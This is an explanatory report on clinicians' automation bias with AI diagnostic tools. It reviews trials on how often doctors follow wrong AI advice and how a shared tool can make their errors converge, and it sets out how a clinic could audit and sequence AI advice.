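Sarah Jabbour and colleagues have run two trials on acute respiratory failure, in which a patient suddenly cannot breathe well enough. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause it, alone or together. The first trial, published in 2023, gave nine written cases to hospital clinicians in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

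Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 points over the clinicians' baseline, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. The explanations should have exposed the bias, since they showed, for instance, that the model was relying on low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with the diagnosis. But according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, clinicians who saw the explanations did no better. A clinic therefore can't assume that displaying a model's reasons will make clinicians follow wrong advice less often.

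The second trial, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), used a trained model's own wrong predictions. In it, 259 clinicians treated three patients on paper without AI, then six with it. For conditions the model tended to get wrong, they made the right treatment decision 62% of the time unaided and 50% after seeing its predictions. That is a following rate of about 0.19, far below the rates for invented BI-RADS categories.

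The average covers two kinds of mistake. Unnecessary treatment rose from 40% to 55%, a loss of about a quarter of the correct decisions not to treat. Missed treatment rose from 31% to 41%, a loss of about one in seven correct decisions to treat. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians, although the trial was too small to test that difference.

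### Computer readings of heart tracings

Computers have interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for decades, so researchers can study how doctors respond to wrong readings in ordinary care. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) covers all the ECGs that software had read as showing one of these two irregular heart rhythms at 31 Swedish primary care centres over six months. Experts reviewed 988 of these ECGs, one per patient, and judged 89 of the diagnoses wrong. The doctor's own interpretation was on file for 77 of those 89, and in 36 (47%) the doctor had accepted the computer's mistake. Twelve patients started blood thinners they did not need, though none had a major bleed.

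These errors had real consequences, but 47% is an acceptance rate, not a following rate, because some of the doctors would have misread the ECG without help. Several of the false readings were also hard to detect. The following rate was 47% if all 77 doctors would have read the ECG correctly on their own, but about 7% if only 57% of them would have.

The 57% figure comes from an earlier randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues, which Lindow and colleagues summarise. Hospital residents read ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation. When the computer was wrong, the residents were right 57% of the time without its interpretation and 48% with it. When the computer was right, their accuracy rose from 53% to 68%. The following rate was therefore about 0.16 for wrong advice and 0.32 for right advice. The residents could partly tell right advice from wrong, but they missed most of the improvement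 that right advice could have brought.

How often doctors accept a computer's wrong ECG readings varies widely between settings. Two hospital studies cited by Lindow and colleagues found that doctors left 24% and 15% of the computer's mistakes uncorrected. In a simulation by Hillson and colleagues, 76% of primary care doctors failed to correct one wrong rhythm reading and 90% failed to correct another.

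### Missing what the advice leaves out

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that research on aviation and other automated systems found both forms of automation bias, acting on wrong advice and missing what it omits, long before the current AI tools. Omissions are harder for a colleague to catch, because the next reader can examine and reject a false alarm marked on the scan but has no mark to question when the software misses a tumour.

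*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured the two kinds of error separately. The researchers asked 120 medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine imaginary patients on a simulated computer system. Each patient's list of drugs included one that was clearly unsafe for that patient. In some scenarios the system gave correct alerts, in others it gave none, and in the rest it failed to flag the unsafe drug and gave a false alert about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

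With no alerts, students missed the unsafe drug in 49% of scenarios. They missed it in 8% when the alert was correct and in 78% when the system warned about the wrong drug. They left out the safe drug in 7% of scenarios without alerts and in 64% when a false alert named it. The following rate was 0.56 for the missing alert and 0.61 for the false one, so the missing alert misled students almost as often as the false alert did. Interruptions and more complicated cases made no detectable difference. Most of the students rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and experienced prescribers might do better.

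Breast screening readers are also influenced when the AI fails to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS readers interpreted 60 mammograms with and without AI marks. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. At least some of these misses therefore happened because readers searched less, not because they saw the tumour and accepted the AI's result.

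Withholding a model's prediction can mislead clinicians even when they are told about it. In one arm of their second trial, Jabbour and colleagues hid the model's wrong predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The clinicians had to tick a box confirming that the message implied nothing about whether the patient had the condition. Unnecessary treatment returned to its baseline of about 40%, but missed treatment stayed at 42%, compared with 31% without AI. The increase in missed treatment was concentrated among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work. They may have read the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, but the trial did not test why.

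A reader can miss the same cancer as the software without having followed its advice. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used an AI system as the first reader and a person as the second. The second readers missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. The AI had also missed it in 32 of those, and in the other 13 the reader dismissed a correct AI mark. The lesions were mostly small or subtle, so the readers might have missed many of the 32 without AI.

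### Clinicians who ignore good advice

Those 13 dismissed marks illustrate the opposite failure. The most thorough study of it is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). The researchers hired 180 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with or without an algorithm's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The algorithm was more accurate than almost two thirds of the radiologists.

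Access to the algorithm's predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average. Their estimates moved towards the algorithm's, but they gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. Diagnoses improved when the algorithm was confident and got worse when it was uncertain, so the advice still misled radiologists in some cases, even though they gave it too little weight on average.

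The radiologists also treated the algorithm's prediction as if it were independent of their own judgment. If both predictions are based on the same ambiguous shadow, the algorithm's matching prediction adds little evidence, but the radiologist becomes as confident as if it were based on separate information.

Doctors can also gain little from an LLM that outperforms them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians would have done much better if they had adopted its answers. They may have dismissed correct suggestions or written poor prompts, but the trial did not measure which.

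Two studies found that clinicians followed wrong AI advice at fairly low rates. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found automation bias "in its purest form" at a rate of about 7%, and AI improved the participants' performance overall. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested a newer type of model that uses tools to work through a case. It found 23.9% over-reliance on incorrect answers and only 4.6% distrust of correct ones. The study defined reliance as ranking the model's answer above the alternatives, not as treating a patient based on it.

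Evidence from patient care is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that found no detectable difference between physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. This is evidence against wholesale copying from the chatbot, but it doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong, because rare copied errors would hardly change the notes as a whole.

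### Which number a clinic should use

The table shows how often clinicians follow wrong advice, as implied by these results. The rates for Qazi and colleagues and for Dratsch and colleagues come from subtracting accuracy under wrong advice from accuracy under right advice, and the rest come from comparisons with unaided reads.

| Study | Source of the wrong advice | Implied following rate |
|---|---|---|
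| Qazi and colleagues | Errors planted in ChatGPT's recommendations | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Invented BI-RADS suggestions | 0.60 for inexperienced readers, 0.57 for moderately experienced, 0.37 for very experienced |
| Kim and colleagues | Commercial software's own false alarms | 0.63, 0.22 and 0 for the same three levels, counting any loss of certainty |
| Jabbour and colleagues, second trial | A trained model's own errors | 0.19 |
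| Tsai and colleagues, in Lindow and colleagues | ECG software's errors | 0.16 |
| Lyell and colleagues, false alerts | Planted | 0.61 |
| Lyell and colleagues, missing alerts | Planted | 0.56 |
| Eye-tracking study, in Sánchez | Cancers that the AI left unmarked | 0.45 |

The figures vary too widely to average, and none transfers directly to a clinic. The most obvious reason is how often the advice was wrong. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases and Dratsch and colleagues in 12 of 40, while the Swedish ECG software was wrong in 9% of its diagnoses of irregular rhythm. Frequent errors make the overall loss of accuracy larger. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 29 points in the cases it affects, it lowers overall accuracy by 14 points when it affects half of all cases but by only 1.5 points when it affects one in twenty. A clinic should therefore take from a trial, at most,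 the rate at which clinicians followed wrong advice, and should use its own tool's error rate.

How often an AI errs may also affect how often people follow its wrong advice. Trial participants who notice several mistakes within an hour may become suspicious, whereas a clinician may see hundreds of good answers before a bad one. The trials would then underestimate how often clinicians follow wrong advice in practice. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment started with ten correct suggestions, which only partly imitates such a long run of good answers.

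Nobody is harmed when a doctor misdiagnoses a written case. Jabbour and colleagues note that clinicians may feel more pressure to be accurate with real patients, so they may check the advice more carefully. Other pressures in practice encourage clinicians to follow the advice. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up on a positive AI finding even if they doubted it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias detectably more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse.

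Planted errors also differ in kind from natural ones. Experimenters pick cases that a competent doctor can solve and errors that a competent doctor can detect, whereas real models often fail on cases that people also find difficult. Clinicians solve fewer of these cases on their own, so wrong advice has fewer correct answers to change, but they are also less able to recognise that the advice is wrong. The way advice is presented also affects performance. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors, those who saw warning signals beside ChatGPT's recommendations scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone.

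A clinic without its own data would do better to repeat its calculations with following rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 than to choose one. It can collect its own data by copying Kim and colleagues' design, in which clinicians read past cases with known diagnoses twice, several weeks apart, once with the tool and once without it. The cases include some that the tool got wrong. Only readings where the tool was wrong and the clinician was right unaided count towards the estimate, and the clinic needs many of them. If the true rate is 0.4, chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 with 30 such readings, and from about 0.3 to 0.5 with 100.

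### When one clinician's mistake becomes a shared one

These rates all describe individuals, but whether following leads to convergent error depends on what the colleague checking the work has seen. Suppose the tool in the hypothetical clinic is wrong about a scan, and that each reader is right 80% of the time unaided and has a following rate of one half.

If only the first reader uses the tool, the first reader is wrong on 60% of these scans and the second on 20%. Both are wrong on 12%, and they disagree on 56%. Without the tool they would have disagreed on only 32%, so one reader's automation bias sends more scans to the third clinician. If both readers use the tool, both are wrong on 36%, so the second reader misses three times as many of the first reader's errors, even though the tool biases each user by the same amount as before.

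Giving each reader a different tool would have a similar protective effect if the tools' errors were independent. If each tool were wrong on 10% of scans, both readers would receive wrong advice on 1% of scans, compared with 10% if they shared a tool. For an open-ended diagnosis, the two tools might also suggest different wrong answers, and the readers would then disagree even if both followed the advice they received.

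When two clinicians see the same wrong diagnosis, and neither would have reached it alone, the chance that both adopt it is f² if they decide independently, where f is the rate at which clinicians follow wrong advice. A rate of 0.3 gives 9% and a rate of 0.6 gives 36%, so doubling the rate quadruples the convergent errors. The true figure is probably higher than f², because some wrong advice is more convincing than the rest and tends to convince both clinicians. If clinicians follow half of a model's errors 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average rate is 0.5, but both clinicians adopt the error 41% of the time instead of the 25% that f² predicts.

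Wrong advice from a person can be just as persuasive as wrong advice from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered physicians' accuracy whichever label it carried. However, a shared model's mistake can reach everyone who consults it about the patient, while a colleague's mistake reaches only the people who ask that colleague.

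A mistake can also spread through the record to people who never saw the original advice. Lindow and colleagues warn that a diagnosis tends to stay with a patient and affect later care. Later checks caught some of the Swedish errors. Five of the 12 patients wrongly taking blood thinners had their diagnosis corrected at follow-up or by the regional anticoagulation service. Cardiologists corrected the computer's diagnosis in all nine cases where the primary care doctor asked one. They may well have seen the same printed diagnosis, so their greater skill may explain those corrections better than independence does.

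*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) came closest to testing the clinic with a shared tool. Three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two of them read each mammogram separately, and if either marked it, two discussed it. They first did this without AI. At least six weeks later, they repeated it with one commercial AI system available to both readers and during the discussion.

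With AI, the process missed 39 cancers that it had found before and found 16 that it had missed, a net loss of 23. The loss arose because the number of cancers that neither reader marked rose from 61 to 84. The number of marked cancers dismissed in discussion was 11 in both rounds. The AI also cut false recalls of healthy women from 124 to 53. The system's threshold suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and it made these readers more cautious about marking anything. Part of the increase in shared misses therefore reflects a general shift towards fewer recalls, and the study cannot separate that shift from readers following the AI on particular scans.

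## Measuring whether clinicians' errors have converged

To see whether a group's errors have converged, researchers need several people's judgements of the same cases, with and without AI, and the correct diagnosis for each case. In the most direct test of this kind, He and colleagues, who defined the dependence penalty, found that trainees' errors overlapped less when the trainees had AI assistance while diagnosing.

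### Lung-cancer diagnosis by 576 novices

He and colleagues ran two experiments at a large teaching hospital in China and registered their plans in advance. The participants were medical trainees new to reading scans. All heard a one-hour lecture and attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. Each then classified 30 chest CT scans as benign or malignant. Fifteen scans showed cancers that surgery and tissue examination had confirmed. The other fifteen showed benign nodules (small lumps) that had not changed significantly in three years.

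The AI tool outlined the nodule, estimated the probability of cancer and listed measurements such as the nodule's volume and density. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans, and the researchers warned its users that it was sometimes wrong. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned 336 trainees to four groups of 84. One group had no AI, one had it only while diagnosing the 30 scans, one had it only during the workshop, and one had it for both.

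To measure shared error, the researchers took each scan a trainee misread, counted how many of the other 83 trainees also misread it, and averaged the counts for each trainee. A trainee who misread two scans, one along with five others and one along with six, scores 5.5. The group's shared error index is the average of these scores, so it cannot exceed 83. The index falls when trainees make fewer mistakes, even if those mistakes overlap as much as before. The table therefore also gives the index expected if the trainees had erred independently, which is roughly their error rate multiplied by 83.

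He and colleagues also simulated committees by forming every possible group of three trainees within each condition and taking the majority diagnosis on each scan. As a check, they randomly split the trainees in each condition into 28 separate committees and repeated the split 5,000 times. The penalties barely changed, so the result does not depend on which trainees are grouped together. However, the repetition adds no new people or scans.

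| AI assistance | One trainee's accuracy | Shared error index | Index if errors were independent | Committee accuracy | Committee accuracy if errors were independent | Dependence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.1 | 27 | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points |
| While diagnosing | 75.5% | 25.7 | 20 | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 points |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 41.3 | 24 | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points |
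| Both | 81.3% | 21.2 | 16 | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points |

When one trainee got a scan wrong without AI, an average of 47 of the other 83 also got it wrong. When trainees used AI during diagnosis, the average was 26. Fewer mistakes account for about 6 of that drop of 21, and the rest came from less overlap between the mistakes that remained. Voting therefore became more useful, with a committee of three's advantage over a single trainee rising from 2.7 points of accuracy without AI to 7.1 points with it.

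Using AI only in the workshop made individual trainees 3.2 points more accurate, which would have raised committee accuracy by 4.1 points if their errors had been independent. Committee accuracy rose by only 2.8 points, so the dependence penalty grew. He and colleagues think the annotated examples taught all the trainees to approach scans the same way, but they did not measure how the trainees reasoned.

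The totals do not show that some committees missed more cancers. Committees whose members had AI only while diagnosing called 13.2% of benign scans malignant, down from 41.5% without AI, but they missed 21.6% of cancers, up from 17.5%. Errors overlapped less overall because so many shared false alarms disappeared. Only the group with AI in both phases reduced both kinds of error, and its committees missed 9.1% of cancers.

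The second experiment, with 240 new trainees, tested whether the benefit lasted. One group had AI for the first 15 scans but not for the last 15. On those last scans, its members were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had AI, and their dependence penalty was 2.6 points, compared with 5.2. They had no advice to copy at that stage, so they must have learned something from the tool. A third group, which saw a simplified version of the AI in the workshop, reached 82.4% accuracy with a penalty of 5.8 points.

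### Why the trainees' errors did not converge

In the hypothetical clinic, readers follow the model half the time whether it is right or wrong, so they come to share its mistakes. The trainees were more selective. Those who had AI only while diagnosing disagreed with it in 67% of the judgements where it was wrong and 23% of those where it was right.

Because there were only two possible answers, a trainee who departed from wrong advice gave the right diagnosis. These trainees were therefore 67% accurate on the five scans that the AI got wrong. They were 77% accurate on the other 25, and unaided trainees averaged 68% over all 30. If the two sets of scans were equally difficult, the aided trainees' following rate was about 0.3 for right advice and close to zero for wrong advice. Some may simply have trusted their own reading rather than recognised the AI's mistakes.

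The trainees also shared many errors before AI was involved. Their index of 47 implies a correlation, r, of about 0.36, well above the 0.25 in the example with easy and difficult scans. A tool that is right where most of a group is wrong can reduce these shared errors. Experienced radiologists may share fewer misconceptions for it to correct.

Several features of the experiments made copying the tool's answer less likely. The scan stayed on the screen, and the tool gave a probability instead of a written diagnosis. A prize of about $29 for the best 3% of participants gave everyone a reason to think. An LLM that gives a busy doctor a complete, well-argued answer may have a different effect. The first experiment's evidence on wrong advice comes from just five scans, and the committee members never spoke to each other. These results show that a shared tool can reduce shared error, but a clinic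 cannot assume that its own tool will do so.

### Rare diseases that doctors and a model both missed

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reduction among experienced doctors. In the study, 42 orthopaedic doctors in China diagnosed 40 written cases unaided, each describing a different rare disease. Later the same day, they diagnosed all the cases again, this time seeing the leading diagnosis and five alternatives that the LLM Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced for each. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among the 27 mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among the 15 senior ones.

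The researchers then counted a case as missed by a group of doctors if half or fewer of its members got it right. After assistance, the number of cases missed by both groups and the model fell from four to three, and the number that all three got right rose from 16 to 27. The number missed by both groups, whatever the model's answer, fell from 17 to 7.

The model's leading diagnosis was wrong in the same four cases throughout, so the doctors could avoid its errors only by disagreeing with it. Most of the senior doctors did so in one case of a rare bone disorder called asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy. The model had ranked another disease first but included the correct one among its alternatives. The ranked list gave them a way to reject the top answer, which a single diagnosis would not have done.

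No doctor switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one in 1,680 pairs of answers, a much better result than in the trials with planted errors. One reason is that the model's four mistakes fell on cases that most doctors had already missed. Another is that the doctors had committed to an answer shortly before. Li and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, so the 437 pairs in which both answers were wrong may include some convergent error, where doctors dropped their own wrong diagnosis for the model's.

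The doctors could not look anything up in the first round, and seeing the same cases twice in a day may have helped them in the second. Both features exaggerate the benefit. The cases came from a published disease catalogue and a registry, so the model's training data may also have included similar descriptions.

### Agreement that rises for good and bad reasons

More studies measure agreement between readers than count the errors they share. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), 13 US physicians read 750 ultrasound images with and without software that looks for eight abnormalities. Agreement between the readers rose from 0.26 to 0.72 with the software, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of the new agreement was on correct answers, since the readers found 88.5% of abnormalities with the software and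 54.2% without it, and raised fewer false alarms when they used it. Employees of the software's maker co-wrote the paper.

When the software was wrong, however, the readers usually agreed with it. They accepted 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms. If two readers decided independently, both would repeat about half of its misses (0.7²) and 58% of its false alarms (0.76²). Like the 47% for the Swedish heart tracings, these are acceptance rates, not following rates. Agreement rose both because the software corrected some errors and because it spread others, and the agreement score cannot separate the two effects.

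*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested radiologists on images of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. Agreement on whole examinations rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with AI. The disagreement that remains matters because in 86 instances most of the radiologists contradicted the AI, and they were right in 76 of them.

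Clinicians who use the same AI do not always converge. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* reports agreement between radiologists of 0.584 without AI and 0.573 with it. Each radiologist's scores were almost identical with and without the software, so its advice had hardly any influence.

Hospital records raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at one US health system as it introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The researchers could not tell which. Patient mortality stayed roughly the same,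 which is evidence against a large harm, but a modest rise in missed or falsely diagnosed clots might not change mortality noticeably.

### Whether models' errors reach human forecasters

Forecasting is convenient for studying shared errors because every question's right answer eventually becomes known. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three LLMs from different companies to forecast 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77.

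Part of that correlation comes from the way Spiro measured error, as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Every forecaster's error is zero or negative when the event happens and zero or positive when it does not. Two people who answered "about 50%" to everything would have almost perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information. The correlation does not show how much the models have in common beyond this effect.

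To test whether LLMs had influenced people's forecasts, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved slightly towards the answers that LLMs later gave, but they also moved towards the truth, as forecasts usually do when news arrives. After adjusting for that, the forecasts moved towards the LLMs' answers by about 0.2 percentage points for every 10-point gap between the community and the models (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7), which is compatible with either no influence or a modest one. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed.

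Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer, since their combined forecasts were considerably more accurate than any of the models'. A doctor who asks an LLM about another specialty has more reason to defer. Spiro's finding is more relevant to clinics. People's errors before ChatGPT already resembled the models' errors from topic to topic, with a correlation of 0.87. This correlation rests on only five topics, but it fits the idea that models learn human mistakes from human writing. If so, a clinician and an LLM could share an error even if neither had seen the other's answer.

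People who can see one another's forecasts share more errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament in which some participants worked in teams. Teammates were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters from different teams, after adjusting for question difficulty and each person's accuracy. Forecasters who had only their training in common showed no such excess. People may not have been assigned to teams at random, so working in a team may not have caused the difference.

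### The choice of baseline

Whether an analyst finds excess agreement can depend on whether they adjust for difficulty. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that "too much agreement" has no meaning until someone specifies how much agreement to expect. They studied AI models answering exam questions, but the argument applies equally to clinicians.

The simplest baseline uses only accuracy, as in the earlier calculation, where two independent readers who are each 80% accurate agree on 68% of cases. Agreement will exceed this figure if some cases are harder than others, even when nothing else links the readers. When Jo and colleagues used a baseline that let difficulty vary across 14,042 questions answered by 72 language models, most of the apparent excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

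In the earlier example with easy and difficult scans, two unaided readers were both wrong twice as often as expected from their accuracy alone, but their errors were independent within each type of scan. An analyst who pooled all the scans could therefore report strongly correlated errors, while one who separated the same readings by difficulty could report no correlation.

The analyst also has to choose which judges to include, because researchers usually infer a question's difficulty from how many judges get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation, because the models' shared errors made certain questions look hard for everyone. The excess among OpenAI's models appeared once they added models from other companies, which got some of those questions right.

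If every reader at a hospital uses the same tool, they may all miss the scans that the tool misses. Those scans will then look difficult, and adjusting for difficulty will remove the effect the hospital is trying to measure. The hospital needs to estimate difficulty from unaided reads or from readers elsewhere. More data from the same readers will not help. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of agreement appear independent. They advise evaluators to decide on theoretical grounds which causes of agreement count as expected, repeat the analysis with several reasonable baselines, and investigate any conflicting results.

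The second lung-cancer experiment shows such a conflict. Among trainees who had lost the AI after 15 scans, the shared error index was about 1.9 times what independent errors would give, compared with 1.8 among trainees who never had it. By that measure, the two groups' errors overlapped to about the same degree. But the correlation, r, was about 0.12 in the group that had lost the AI and 0.23 in the group that never had it. Both calculations use the published accuracy and index. Shared errors were rarer in the group that had lost the AI, but the two measures lead to different conclusions about whether that group's errors were also more independent.

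A clinic can avoid much of the confusion between the tool's effect and case difficulty by having the same people judge the same cases with and without the tool. The cases are then equally difficult in both conditions, so difficulty can't explain a change in how often both clinicians are wrong. That rate also matters in itself, because these errors harm patients whether the cause is a shared tool or a difficult scan.

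### An audit that a clinic can run

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes a first check before a hospital adopts an LLM. Clinicians diagnose a set of past cases unaided, the LLM diagnoses the same cases, and the hospital sorts them into four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the LLM wrong, and both wrong. The cases that only the clinician got wrong show which errors the LLM might help correct, and those that only the LLM got wrong show where it might mislead clinicians.

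In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong on 9.5%, the model on 7.5% and both on 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.7%. The check shows in advance whether a model tends to fail on the same cases as clinicians, but not what happens once two clinicians both consult it. To find that out, the clinic has to observe them using the tool, and an audit could run as follows.

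1. List everything that the clinicians' judgements share. This includes the tool and its version, the base model beneath it, the evidence it searches and any AI-written summary in the patient's record. Note who sees each item and when.
2. Choose past cases whose correct diagnosis does not depend on the tool, because tissue examination, surgery or long follow-up established it. Run the tool on all of them and mark the ones it gets wrong.
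3. Have two clinicians judge each case separately, once unaided and once with the tool, at least four weeks apart. Half of the readings should start with the tool, so that practice does not favour one condition. Remove AI-written summaries from the unaided reads.
4. For each pair of readings, record whether the clinicians disagreed, whether both were wrong and, if so, whether they gave the same wrong answer. Decide beforehand which terms count as the same diagnosis.
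5. Compare the three rates with and without the tool. Do this separately for patients with and without the disease, and for cases that the tool gets right and wrong.

If disagreement and joint error both fall, the tool is mostly correcting mistakes that the two clinicians shared. If disagreement falls while joint error rises, the second clinician is catching fewer of the first clinician's mistakes. Joint error can also stay level while the two clinicians give the same wrong answer more often, as in the earlier example of an open-ended diagnosis.

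The reference diagnosis limits what the audit can detect. Doctors who review records often differ about what counts as a mistake. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), pairs of physicians independently rated 1,387 cases, and their agreement on diagnostic errors was 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A panel that consulted the same AI tool as the clinicians would be worse still, because it could mark a shared error as correct.

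Even random mistakes in the reference distort the result. Suppose the reference is wrong on 2% of scans in the hypothetical clinic. Whenever both readers are right about one of those scans, the audit counts them as both wrong. The measured joint error becomes 5.2% without the model and 5.9% with it, instead of 4.0% and 4.5%. The measured rise is 0.7 points instead of 0.5 because both readers are right more often when they use the model, so the audit records more false joint errors.

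### How many cases the audit needs

In the hypothetical clinic, a following rate of one half lowers disagreement between the first two readers from 32% to 21%. With 200 pairs of readings in each condition, that difference is about 2.5 standard errors, more than chance alone would usually produce. Joint error rises only from 4.0% to 4.5%, which is far harder to detect. The table gives the approximate number of pairs needed in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting each change at the 5% significance level, treating the two conditions as separate samples.

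| What the audit compares | Unaided | With the model | Pairs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 32% | 21% | 250 |
| Joint error, all scans | 4.0% | 4.5% | 25,500 |
| Joint error, scans the model gets right | 4% | 1% | 420 |
| Joint error, scans the model gets wrong | 4% | 36% | 30 |
| Same wrong answer, when readers name a diagnosis | 0.8% | 2.9% | 640 |

A clinic that collected 250 pairs would therefore learn that disagreement had fallen, but it would learn almost nothing about whether joint error had changed. Less disagreement alone does not prove harm, because two readers also disagree less when both become more accurate.

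Using the same cases in both conditions reduces the 25,500 to about 18,500, assuming that each reader's opinion of a scan stays the same between sessions. That is still too many for almost any clinic. The check that Amoei and colleagues suggest for a clinician and a model has the same problem. It rejects a model if the joint error rate exceeds 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent, and requires more cases if the confidence interval spans that threshold. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

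Separating the scans that the model gets right from those it gets wrong is much more efficient. The overall change is small because two larger changes nearly cancel. Joint error rises by 32 points on the 10% of scans that the model gets wrong and falls by 3 points on the other 90%, for a net rise of 0.5 points (3.2 − 2.7). A few hundred pairs or fewer are enough to detect each change. The clinic would have to run the model on about 300 past cases to find 30 scans that it gets wrong, but this takes no clinician's time once the correct diagnoses are known.

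The clinic can then combine the two results using the model's error rate in its own patients. In this example, the model increases joint error overall if its error rate is above about 8.6% and reduces joint error if the rate is lower. Estimating an error rate near 10% to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 cases. Each case needs only the model's output and a reliable diagnosis, and hospitals using the same version could pool their cases if their patients are similar.

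These numbers refer to distinct cases. Ten clinicians who read one scan form 45 pairs, but all 45 depend on the same image and the same advice, so they provide little evidence about how the group would do on another scan. An audit with many readers and few cases will look more precise than it is. The clinic should also mix the cases that the model gets wrong among many that it gets right, so that readers don't become unusually suspicious of it.

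## Deciding when the clinician sees the AI's answer

If an audit finds that a shared tool is spreading its mistakes, a clinic can keep the tool and change when clinicians see its output. The clinic has to decide whether clinicians form a view before they see the model's answer, and whether the model is given the clinician's view before it answers. The usual labels, "AI first" and "AI second", describe only the first of these decisions. A clinician who asks the AI second may paste their own diagnosis into the chat along with the case, in which case the model's opinion is not independent of theirs.

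### Four possible orders

| Order | Who can influence whom | Independent judgement left on record |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI influences the clinician from the start | The AI's answer |
| Clinician first, then an AI that receives the clinician's answer | The clinician influences the AI, whose answer then influences the clinician's final decision | The clinician's first answer |
| Both separately, then compared | Neither influences the other's first answer, but the AI can influence the clinician's final decision | Both first answers |
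| Both separately, with the AI's answer shown only if they differ | As above, but the clinician sees the AI's answer only when it contradicts theirs | Both first answers |

If the clinician sees the AI's answer first, nobody can later find out what the clinician would have concluded alone. The AI may also limit which diagnoses the clinician considers. *Four fields, one week* (Bihorac, 2026) reports that Yair Edden, of Sheba Medical Center in Israel, argues that clinicians decide "what the case is becoming" when they write the differential diagnosis. Doctors rarely reach a diagnosis they have not first thought of, so an AI that drafts the list influences which ones they can reach. In the chest-pain case, a chatbot's list that left out aortic dissection would make the clinician less likely to reach that diagnosis.

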